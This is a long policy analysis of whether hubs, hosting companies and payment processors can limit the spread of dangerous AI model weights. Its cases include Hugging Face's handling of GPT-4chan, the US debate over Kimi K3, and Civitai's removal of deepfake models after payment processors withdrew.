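# Can pressure on hosting, payment and model-hub companies limit the spread of dangerous AI model weights?

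## Which companies stand between a published model file and the people who want it?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, saved as a file. Training software runs a huge number of examples through the model and adjusts the numbers a little each time, until the model's predictions are good enough to be useful. The numbers then stay fixed. Anyone with the file, a suitable computer and some freely available code can run the model without asking its developer.

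Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall a copy once it is on someone else's machine.

Biological design models learn from data such as protein sequences and genomes, and predict or propose new sequences and structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so it can be written as a string of letters. A detergent maker might have an enzyme (a protein that speeds up chemical reactions) that breaks down grease in warm water, and want one that works in cold water. A model trained on millions of natural proteins can propose a few hundred altered versions that will probably fold properly and keep working, and the maker's laboratory then produces and tests the best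 candidates. The worry is that a capable enough model could also help someone design something very harmful, and that its weights, once public, would be as easy to copy as any other file.

Most people get weights from a website, and a website relies on other companies to operate. Governments, campaigners or worried developers might pressure those companies to stop a file from spreading.

### One file, from upload to download

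A university group that has trained the enzyme model and wants others to use it would open an account at a model hub, a site where users upload, find and download models. It would then upload the weights with a page that describes them. Hugging Face, a company based in the United States and France, runs the largest general-purpose hub. Civitai specialises in image models, and ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba set up, serves mainly Chinese users.

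A hub often rents storage from a hosting company, typically a large cloud provider. A content delivery network (CDN) usually sits between that storage and the public, keeping copies of the site's files on servers near its users and shielding the site from attack. A domain registrar registers the hub's domain name. People can find a model's page through a search engine, and their internet access provider delivers the file. If the hub charges for anything, a payment processor handles the card payment.

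| Company | What it can withhold | Can it tell that the file is a model? | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The single file, or easy access to it | Yes, the uploader labels it | Another hub, or any website |
| Storage host | Disk space, and so potentially every file on the site | Sometimes; it can read unencrypted files but rarely looks | Another host or the hub's own machines, after a slow move |
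| CDN | Fast delivery and protection from attack | Usually; the file passes through its servers | Another CDN; a site can also run without one, slower and more exposed |
| Domain registrar | The site's name | No, it deals only in names | Another registrar, or a new name |
| Internet access provider | Its own customers' connection to the site | Rarely; encryption hides the file, though often not the site's name | Another provider, or a connection through another network |
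| Search engine | A listing in its results | Only from the page that describes it | Another search engine, the hub's own search, a shared link |
| Payment processor | Card payments to the site | No, it handles a merchant and an amount | Another processor, though a few card networks stand behind most of them |

The hub is the only company here whose everyday tools let it remove one model without affecting the rest. A registrar that objects to one enzyme model can only disable the whole site's domain name, so it can mostly just threaten to do that, and the hub's staff still have to delete the file. A payment processor can put similar pressure on a hub that relies on subscriptions, which may not last long without card payments, but a hub that gives everything away can carry on without them.

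Hubs can also restrict a model without deleting it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that a hub can turn off the feature that lets visitors try a model in the browser, drop the model from its front page, require an account to download it, or make each user accept a contract and provide contact details. Gorwa and Veale doubt that requiring a contract and contact details does much, since hubs did not verify the details, and they suggest the term "friction theatre". Hugging Face applied a stricter check when Meta released its Llama 2 language models, allowing downloads only to people on a list of e-mail addresses that came from outside the hub. Even this check does not control what happens to the file after it is downloaded.

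### Routes with few companies or none

The university group could have skipped the hub and put the file on the university's own server. The university would then be the host and own the address, no payment would be involved, and there would probably be no CDN. That would leave the registrar, the search engines, the access providers and the university itself. The university has funders and a reputation to protect, so it may well give in to pressure sooner than a commercial file-sharing site would.

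Peer-to-peer sharing needs no hosting company. Users send pieces of the file to one another, and a newcomer needs only a short text link that identifies the file. The software uses the link to find people who hold it. Respectable companies also release models this way. In comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2024, Hugging Face cited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its Grok model by posting such a link on the social network X. No company has the file on a server that it could wipe, though an access provider can still interfere with the traffic, and X could have deleted the post.

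According to the same comments, a hub can attach a warning to a model, add a barrier to access or remove the model, whereas someone who wants to update or withdraw a peer-to-peer release has to reach its users some other way. This account of the mechanics is correct, although Hugging Face has an obvious interest in a comparison that makes hubs look like the responsible choice.

Then there is the private copy, handed over on a disk or sent to a colleague. It may involve no company at all.

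Even with these routes available, the hub matters, largely because it makes models easy to find. Gorwa and Veale quote a handbook by Hugging Face researchers, who recall that early on "pretrained models were just posted anywhere" and that people struggled to find one that worked with their software. Removing a model from a hub brings back some of that difficulty. This will deter a student who was browsing, but someone looking for that specific model by name will face a longer search, and how much longer depends on who else kept a copy.

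### Why hubs find models hard to judge

A hub that wants to refuse dangerous models first has to identify them. Reading the file helps little, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a human. Gorwa and Veale attribute this difficulty to a model being both content and a general tool.

A model's content is whatever a user can get out of it. GPT-J, an open-weight language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a suitable prompt can make it reproduce passages word for word. The rules for ordinary files apply fairly well to this case, since it is hard to see why a hub that may not host a text may host a model that reproduces it on request. The rules are harder to apply to what Gorwa and Veale call semantic reconstruction, in which a model may assemble a biography from scattered facts, or imitate an artist's style, without copying any single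 item in its training data. Moderators may not discover that a model can do this until it is in wide use.

Moderators could judge the tool by the use its developer intended, by misuse that has actually occurred, or by the uses the model makes possible. Gorwa and Veale liken these tests to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is by far the easiest to check, since the uploader usually states it on the model's page. To apply the other two tests, moderators would need to monitor events outside the platform or have the expertise to weigh evidence about harm.

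None of the three tests works well for biological design models. The stated purpose will be something like designing better enzymes, and it will nearly always be sincere. Waiting for actual misuse is a poor plan when the first misuse could be a catastrophe, though it makes sense for a model that produces insulting text, because the hub can act after the first complaints. To judge possible use, the hub would need biologists.

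Hugging Face faced the general problem in June 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a hate-filled section of the message board 4chan. He let the chatbot post there over 30,000 times and uploaded the weights to the hub as GPT-4chan. Three days later the chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he disapproved of the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and the features for trying it out were removed. Staff eventually blocked all access, after failing to find a licence or sign-up condition that would limit the model to research.

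The company had no content policy for such a case at the time. By August 2023 it had one that restricted, among other things, content that promotes weapons development. That wording would cover a model whose uploader advertises it for harm. The enzyme model's page does not promote weapons development, whatever the weights can do. In its 2024 comments, Hugging Face compared systems designed specifically for harm to malware and treated dual-use systems as a different problem. Gorwa and Veale found hubs reluctant to act against any model with a plausible beneficial use, and nearly every biological design model has one.

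The law also left the hubs mostly free to decide their own terms for models. The heaviest duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a giant software-sharing site that also hosts models, reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. Lesser duties still applied, such as enforcing their own terms proportionately.

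### Who owns the largest hub

Anyone who wanted to influence those decisions would have few companies to approach. In November 2023 Gorwa and Veale listed eleven model marketplaces. Nine were under US jurisdiction, and one of these, Hugging Face, was also under French jurisdiction. The nine included GitHub, owned by Microsoft, and Kaggle, owned by Google. Of the other two, one was in Hong Kong and one was a peer-to-peer service whose location they gave as unknown. The list omits the Chinese platform ModelScope, so it overstates the US share of hosting.

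Hugging Face held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale already called it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. By September 2026 its users were sharing more than 3 million models. These counts show the site's size but are weak evidence of its market share, because many of the models are variants of one another and a popular file can be on several sites at once.

The September 2026 figure comes from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, which announced on September 3 that it had agreed to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA was already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models.

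The sale has not gone through. US Department of Justice officials have asked whether it would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In November NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned, so he will not be there to carry out his promise of openness. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, but the company gave no further details on the status of the deal, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). In early December NVIDIA still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

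It is hard to say whether Hugging Face would be easier to pressure under NVIDIA. A chipmaker gains when more people run more models, so NVIDIA would have a motive to resist removals, and it has the money to do so. One investor who spoke to Axios for *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) gave roughly that explanation for the purchase, saying that cheap, plentiful models widen the market for chips. But NVIDIA is also a very large American company with a great deal of business before the US government, which gives officials more ways to apply pressure than they had with a start-up. An analyst in the same article noted that the owner would learn which models are trending and which datasets customers download. That information has commercial value, and it could also help someone notice early that a worrying model was spreading.

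### Reach, speed and leakage

Three measures make it possible to compare one control with another.

Reach is the share of copies, or of routes to a copy, that a control affects. If the enzyme model is on two hubs, a university server and a peer-to-peer network, a takedown at one hub (removal by the company that hosts the file) affects one route in four. It is often better to weight each route by how many people use it, because counting routes equally can mislead when nine in ten downloaders use the same one.

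Speed is the time until the control takes effect, measured either from the decision to act or from publication. Once a hub decides to remove a file, it can do so almost at once. For GPT-4chan, the control took effect at least three days after publication, and everyone who had downloaded the weights by then kept them.

Leakage is the share of people seeking the file who still obtain it after the control is in place. It depends on reach and on how many people switch routes. Let *r* be the share of seekers whose usual route the control closes, and *s* the share of those people who then find another. If everyone on the remaining routes succeeds,

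leakage = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *s*.

Suppose a takedown closes the route that 90% of seekers would have used (*r* = 0.9), and 30% of those people find the file elsewhere (*s* = 0.3). Leakage is then 0.10 + 0.27, or 37%. That would be a good result against casual users, but *s* varies a lot from person to person. For someone with the patience and skill to try every route, *s* is close to 1 as long as any route stays open, so leakage is also close to 1, however large *r* is.

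## Why act through providers, and how much would that have to achieve?

Pressure on a model hub could limit how many people get the file, even if a patient and skilled person will find it anyway, because most other people rely on a few large companies that a court can reach.

Mark MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, makes this case. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government to test open-weight models for danger, as it had begun to do with closed ones. Testing achieves little if people can keep using models that fail, so he also wants to ban those models, and then has to explain how anyone could enforce a ban on a file.

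He answers that people seeking a banned model would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, or run the model on servers from a cloud firm such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban can reach all of these companies. Some copies would survive underground, but ordinary companies and users would want them about as little as they want stolen credit cards.

If an American developer's model failed a test before release, the developer could withhold the weights. Providers matter when a foreign developer ignores the test or when the test misses something. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide, and people could then adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design (CNAS, 2026).

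MacCarthy's point about attractiveness is convincing for businesses, but they are not the ones who would design a pathogen. A bank will not build its customer service on a banned model when a legal one does nearly the same job. Someone planning an attack, however, already risks a long prison sentence, and an illegal download adds little to that risk.

Users depend on these companies more for some models than for others. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fills 1.56 terabytes and needs far more computing power than most people own, so most of its users will need a cloud firm. The argument for acting through providers suits a model like that. If a model runs on a computer the user already has, providers can control only the download, and the user may not need a model hub for that.

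Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, takes the opposite view in a passage that MacCarthy quotes: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng expects a US ban to stop legitimate American companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad, who would download the file anyway. An article in Just Security likewise calls a rush to ban Chinese models "bound to fail", because nobody can recall weights that are already on someone's hardware.

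Peng's figure of "minutes" is right for people with very fast connections. K3 would take about two minutes to download over a data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second, and about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Either way, people would have the first copies before a government could issue an order. Peng is less convincing about whom a ban would stop. Besides law-abiding researchers and determined attackers, there are people with bad intentions but little patience, and some of them would give up.

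MacCarthy compares Peng's objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law, and he credits gun bans with greatly improving public safety. A ban that some people evade can be worth having, but each gun, pirated film or abusive image does its own harm, so a government that halves the number very roughly halves the damage. With a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe, halving the number of holders may achieve much less, depending on who loses access. MacCarthy also accepts that hosts and users outside US jurisdiction are a serious gap, which he hopes cooperation with China would narrow.

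### The American debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot first offered K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the file). K3 was cheap and beat leading American models on some coding tests, and American companies already used Chinese models heavily. Within days, US officials and companies were arguing about whether American firms should be free to host it.

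The administration had considered several restrictions in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The one aimed most directly at hosts was an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would not have banned hosting, but no host can guarantee the security of a huge file of numbers that nobody can read, so a cautious company would probably have dropped the models.

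The Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed firm, and the department is likely to refuse one. Axios reported that a listing would also effectively cut off US access to the laboratories' models. Someone who downloads a model ships nothing to its developer, so this effect would probably come from company lawyers advising against any dealings with a blacklisted firm. Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain rules, and two security agencies considered issuing a public warning.

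Officials who wanted light regulation stopped all of this in 2025, but the ideas came back after K3 appeared and some of those officials had left. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), the government also held off on adding DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, to the Entity List for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, but the government had still not made it by June 2026.

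The government could restrict closed models much more easily. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use two of its newest models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Foreign customers lost access to one model for about three weeks, and the other remained limited to approved US institutions. A letter to Moonshot could not restrict K3 in the same way once its weights had been released.

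A formal ban may be unnecessary if the aim is to change what American businesses do. One of Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" approach that combines procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which competes with these models, had predicted something similar in a post that appears in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He wrote that officials could create enough legal risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off", but advised against scaring the largest cloud firms out of serving the models, because that would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". His warning also applies to dangerous weights, because a large cloud firm answers official letters and usually knows who is paying, while the provider that takes on its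 former customers may not.

Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the administration on July 22 to oppose a ban. Their group, the Little Tech Association, includes the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the encrypted e-mail company Proton. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that they feared a ban would leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They also wrote that published weights cross borders at almost no cost, so the government should concentrate on measures that it can observe and enforce. Peng makes the same argument about enforcement, and it does not depend on the start-ups' obvious commercial interest in cheap models.

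According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), the start-ups also made concessions in the letter. They accepted tougher rules for Chinese-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure, provided that hosting or fine-tuning public weights in the United States did not by itself trigger those rules. They also accepted that the government might stop an American developer from publishing weights if it could show that publication creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. A dangerous biological design model could fall under that exception.

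Two days later NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published their own letter against broad restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. A White House official had already dismissed reports of the administration's plans as "baseless speculation". Politico's sources, cited in Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, said senior officials had discussed the issue without seriously considering an outright ban.

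Officials accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and they worried about security flaws in models that American companies rely on. Most of the debate had little to do with attackers getting hold of a dangerous tool, although British and American government testers did examine K3's hacking skills and found them well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Pressure on hosts suits the worries about copying and security flaws because American businesses are the ones that have to change their behaviour. It might hardly reduce the risk of a would-be attacker getting a model, even if every bank and software company in the country obeyed the rules.

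### What K3's licence changed

Any company with revenue above $20 million a year that wants to sell K3 as a cloud service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Companies and researchers can still run the model for their own purposes without paying. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

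Moonshot presumably wanted a share of the revenue, but getting it may also have made K3 easier for Washington to restrict. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit the use of ordinary open weights. A court might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information instead of a service or transaction that the government can control. It would be much harder for a court to treat a signed contract with Moonshot that way. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions could forbid Americans from doing any business with Moonshot.

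This is a problem for MacCarthy's claim that a US ban can reach hubs and cloud firms. US law applies to the companies, but existing powers may not cover what they do with a free file. A university that publishes an enzyme model under an open licence does not have to sign a contract with any host, and an American university is not a foreign adversary. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before officials could order a hub to remove the model.

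### Decisions since July

In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which developers submit closed models for review before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which called policy on Chinese open models "far from resolved". MacCarthy was responding to this exclusion of open models.

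The Department of Homeland Security went further on October 19, ordering federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' services built on them, and to stop buying them. The order is based on a 2018 law on federal supply chains, according to Farrell (2026) in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. It does not prohibit model hubs or cloud firms from hosting DeepSeek's models for everyone else. It might still influence which models cloud providers and other businesses choose, according to experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

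In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in rented data centres, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That could slow the training of future models, but it does not affect weights already on a hub.

China itself may end up imposing the strictest new control on Chinese weights. On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI technology and required companies to register such exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft's thresholds include a size of two trillion parameters, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), and K3 is well above that. Foreign customers could still use many Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft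 did not make clear what counts as exporting a model, which matters a great deal for weights that anyone can download.

### Is one copy enough?

Peng's objection is strongest if a single surviving copy makes a ban useless. A simple formula can test that idea.

Suppose that *n* people would misuse a model if they had it. After a control takes effect, a share *r* of them still obtain it. (Here *r* is the leakage, not the *r* of the earlier formula.) Each person who holds the model causes a catastrophe with probability *q*.

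Any one person then obtains the model and succeeds with probability *rq*, and does not succeed with probability 1 − *rq*. If each person's outcome is independent of the others', the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *rq*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

risk = 1 − (1 − *rq*)^*n*.

All the numbers that follow are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are no guide to the size of the real risk.

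If 20 people each have a 1% chance of success with the model and all of them get it, the risk that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%. If a control cuts *r* from 1 to 0.1, the risk is 1 − 0.999^20, or 2.0%. On average two of the 20 people still have the model, but the risk falls by about nine-tenths because a copy is dangerous only if its holder succeeds in using it. Even the 37% leakage from the earlier takedown example would reduce the risk to 7.1%. Getting it below 1% would require keeping leakage to about 5%.

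Now suppose the 20 people differ. One is skilled, with a 10% chance of success, and always gets the file. The other 19 have a 0.5% chance each. With no control, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.995^19, or 18.2% again. The control now hinders only the 19, cutting their *r* to 0.1 as before. The risk falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9995^19, or 10.9%. Even a perfect control on those 19 would leave the risk at 10%.

The remaining risk is more than five times as high when the skilled person slips through, even though the control keeps the model from almost as many people. It stops about 17 of the 20 in that case, compared with 18 on average when it hinders everyone. The result depends on whether the people who are good at finding a file are also the people who could do the most damage with it. The two groups probably overlap, since a difficult biological project takes patience and contacts, which also help with a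 search. But the overlap is unlikely to be complete, because a good biologist can be bad with computers.

The result also depends on the assumption of independence. One person who gets the file can pass it to the others, which raises *r* again. Everyone who holds the file also has the same model, so their chances of success are linked. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is good enough for any of the 20 to succeed with it, and a 99% chance that it is no use to any of them. The risk without a control is then 1%. Cutting *r* to 0.1 only lowers the risk to about 0.9%, because one copy is enough if the model works, and there is still an 88% chance that at least one person has the file.

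Image abuse differs because each person who uses a model to make sexual pictures of someone without consent creates their own victims, so the total harm grows roughly with the number of users. Cutting *r* from 1 to 0.1 for everyone removes about 90% of the harm. If one user in 20 always gets the file and *r* falls to 0.1 only for the other 19, the equivalent of 2.9 users remain on average, and the harm still falls by about 85%. The catastrophe risk fell by only 40% under the same conditions. The number of users is only a rough guide to the harm, since one prolific user can hurt more people than a hundred occasional ones.

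## What did payment and hosting companies change at the image-model hubs?

Payment companies have already pushed one model hub to delete tens of thousands of models. These models made realistic, often sexual pictures of real people, mostly women, without their consent. A control that stops only casual users can still prevent a lot of this kind of harm.

Before most of the pressure took effect, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Some of the targets were little known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

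Four in five of these models were tagged "LoRA". A LoRA is a small file of weights, made by fine-tuning, that a user loads together with a base model such as Stable Diffusion. Some uploaders needed only about 20 photographs of their target and a home computer with a good graphics card, so a deleted LoRA is far easier to remake than a deleted base model.

Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but its rules did not clearly prohibit a model that could make such pictures on someone's own computer. An uploader could stay within the rules by choosing sample images that weren't sexual or suggestive. Civitai was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors, so the site could apparently keep out a category of model when it decided to.

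### How Civitai's users paid for models

Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar. In late 2023 it introduced bounties, which let a user describe a model or picture and offer Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, and that at least one was for a person with no significant public presence online.

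Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 61% were requests for a LoRA, and users had paid the reward for 84% of all bounties. The researchers identified 323 requests to depict real people, of which 290 targeted women. They classed only 24 of the 323 as adult content, but someone who has a LoRA of a person's face can later use it to make sexual images, and many people could use a LoRA that one buyer had paid for.

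Even so, bounties explain little of the supply. If all 323 requests had each produced a model, they would account for less than 1% of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Tips for all the models in that count came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Some uploaders also earned a share of Civitai's revenue through its creator programme, but most were probably sharing models as a hobby. Civitai needed the money more than they did, because sales of Buzz and memberships helped pay for a site that delivered millions of free downloads.

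### From new rules to a cutoff

Stripe processed Civitai's payments even though Stripe's policies ruled out adult content, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Civitai switched to another payment company in August 2024, as it announced in *Paddle* (2024). Civitai later said that in January 2025 processors told it to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments.

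Civitai offered its payment processors less than that when it changed its rules in April 2025. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, as well as images of guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed content showing real people, but made it harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. In a later post about its moderation system, Civitai confirmed that it had added several content categories that month to meet the processors' needs.

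The processor, which Civitai did not name, left anyway. On May 20 Civitai announced that card payments would stop on May 23, and the processor pulled out a day before that. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai said that the April changes had "opened some doors" but that processors still found the site too risky. It kept the new rules because specialist processors, which accept riskier merchants, would not start talks without them.

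Those talks led to the largest removal. On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. It wrote in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to finish within the week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. The ban also covered innocent material, such as fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face. In a note added to its press release *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute said it expected all 35,000 or so models studied by its researchers, Hawkins and colleagues, to disappear.

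The payment partners' deadline explains the breadth and timing of the ban better than the other pressures on Civitai at the time. Civitai also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* gave some of the credit to 404 Media's own reporting. But the Take It Down Act deals with intimate images published without consent, and it would hardly require anyone to delete non-sexual depictions of a character such as Indiana Jones.

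The January ultimatum targeted pornography in general, but Civitai ultimately stopped hosting models of real people, clothed or not, and kept most of its pornography. This probably helped victims more than the original demand would have, since a ban on adult content could have left up thousands of face models whose sample pictures weren't sexual. The outcome was partly luck, because the payment companies were protecting themselves from a risky kind of merchant, and what they consider risky need not match the harm a model can do.

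A second hub, Tensor.Art, soon came under the same pressure. In July 2025 the site, which also lets users share models and make images, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic material and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It also disabled a feature that let people easily import their models from Civitai. Tensor.Art blamed mandatory requirements from credit card organisations and believed that the import feature had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai (404 Media, 2025).

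### How Civitai takes payment now

Civitai kept operating after it lost card payments, but fewer people bought Buzz. It sold annual memberships before the cutoff, then tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. Civitai (2025) reported on October 13 that the number of Buzz buyers had fallen from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. With the same announcement, the company turned Civitai Green from a filtered view of the main site into a separate site without adult content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. The main site kept its adult content and remained without card payments.

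In April 2026, Civitai made its original address the safe-for-work site and moved adult material to a second one, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* describes the second site as accepting only cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor with a reason to make Civitai look inconvenient, but the claim fits the earlier arrangement. The safe-for-work site presumably still takes cards, because access to card payments was the reason for separating the two.

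Both sites were still running in November 2026, according to the copies of Civitai's changelog in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Creators can now give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site, but both sites share the same files. For models listed on both sites, the split changed what visitors see and how they pay, but the weights remained available.

Paid custom work has also continued. On November 20 Civitai launched a service for hiring a creator to make, for example, a LoRA, with the customer's Buzz held back until the customer accepts the result. Civitai's ban on models of real people was still in force when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, but they found that both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on the site. In their earlier data, from before the ban, Civitai displayed a warning notice on 86% of the non-sexual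 requests for real people but only 58% of the sexual ones, which suggests that it had trouble recognising the worst cases.

### Two hosting companies that withdrew

In 2023 Civitai had lost a different kind of supplier, OctoML, which provided the computing power that let visitors make images on Civitai's site. OctoML stopped working with Civitai after 404 Media published an investigation into abusive images. Civitai also began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. Within days, Civitai told users that it had found a possible replacement for OctoML and that adult image generation might return "as soon as tomorrow", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

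OctoML could interrupt image generation on the site, which probably mattered to people without a powerful computer. But it had no control over the models, which users could still download and run at home. The episode also shows that a supplier can be easy to replace when many companies sell the same service.

MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed altogether in May 2025. Its operators wrote on the home page that a critical service provider, which they did not name, had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch. If their account is true, the loss of data may have mattered more than the loss of service, because a site with a good backup can move to another host. The case is also weaker evidence about model weights because MrDeepFakes was mainly a place to watch videos. A large video collection and its community take years to rebuild,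 but anyone with a copy of a LoRA can repost it in minutes.

### Why payment companies have so much power over paid trade

The best evidence that payments can be a weak point comes from spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam e-mail, followed the links to the shops and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money. A few banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised.

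Spammers could replace a domain name or a server cheaply and quickly. Replacing a bank was much harder, because a new merchant account could take days or weeks to arrange and few banks wanted the business. Spammers also had no reason to keep a shop open if it could not take payments, so pressure on a few banks could achieve more than trying to shut down thousands of websites.

Civitai's experience fits this fairly well. Nearly five months passed before it could offer cards again, and then only on a site without adult content. But its customers had more alternatives than most spam customers had in 2011, and it still had 47% as many buyers in September as in April. These counts don't measure how much each buyer spent, but they suggest that cutting off cards now damages a determined business without necessarily closing it.

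Civitai also differs from a spam pharmacy because most of what it distributes is free. Payment pressure affected the free models indirectly, because Civitai was willing to delete them to get its card income back. Uploaders who had never earned any money also lost their models.

### What could a payment company cut off from a scientific model?

The university group with the enzyme model is funded by a research grant and releases the weights for free through a general-purpose hub, so a payment processor has no transaction to refuse. Academic groups commonly release models this way.

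The processor could still threaten the hub, as processors threatened Civitai, but this would be much harder with Hugging Face. Hugging Face has business customers who can pay by bank transfer, and it will have a very rich parent company if the sale to NVIDIA goes through. The processor would also have to put millions of ordinary models at risk over one file that its own staff cannot judge.

Payment companies could do more if people started selling biological models or related services. They could refuse to serve anyone who sells copies of withdrawn weights, charges for access to a running model or adapts a model for a fee. Paid adaptation may matter most, because it would help someone who has the weights but lacks the skill to modify them.

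A processor could in principle also decline a card payment for rented computing power, but it would not know what the customer meant to run. The cloud company could find out more easily. Someone planning a serious crime would also have good reasons to avoid paying by card.

None of this affects a scientist or attacker who downloads a free file and runs it on a computer they already have. A payment company can do almost nothing about this unless it can get the hub to act.

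### How far and how fast the pressure worked

Getting one hub to act can achieve a lot when that hub hosts most of the models. Hawkins and colleagues also checked by hand a narrower set of about 15,000 image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found 2,081 meant to depict real people, and 1,884 of these (about 90%) were on Civitai. They left out other sites, private sharing and rarely used models, so Civitai's share of all such models may well have been lower. Still, a ban at Civitai alone could cover most of the models of real people that an ordinary user would have found on the two hubs, and Tensor.Art's restrictions covered another hub.

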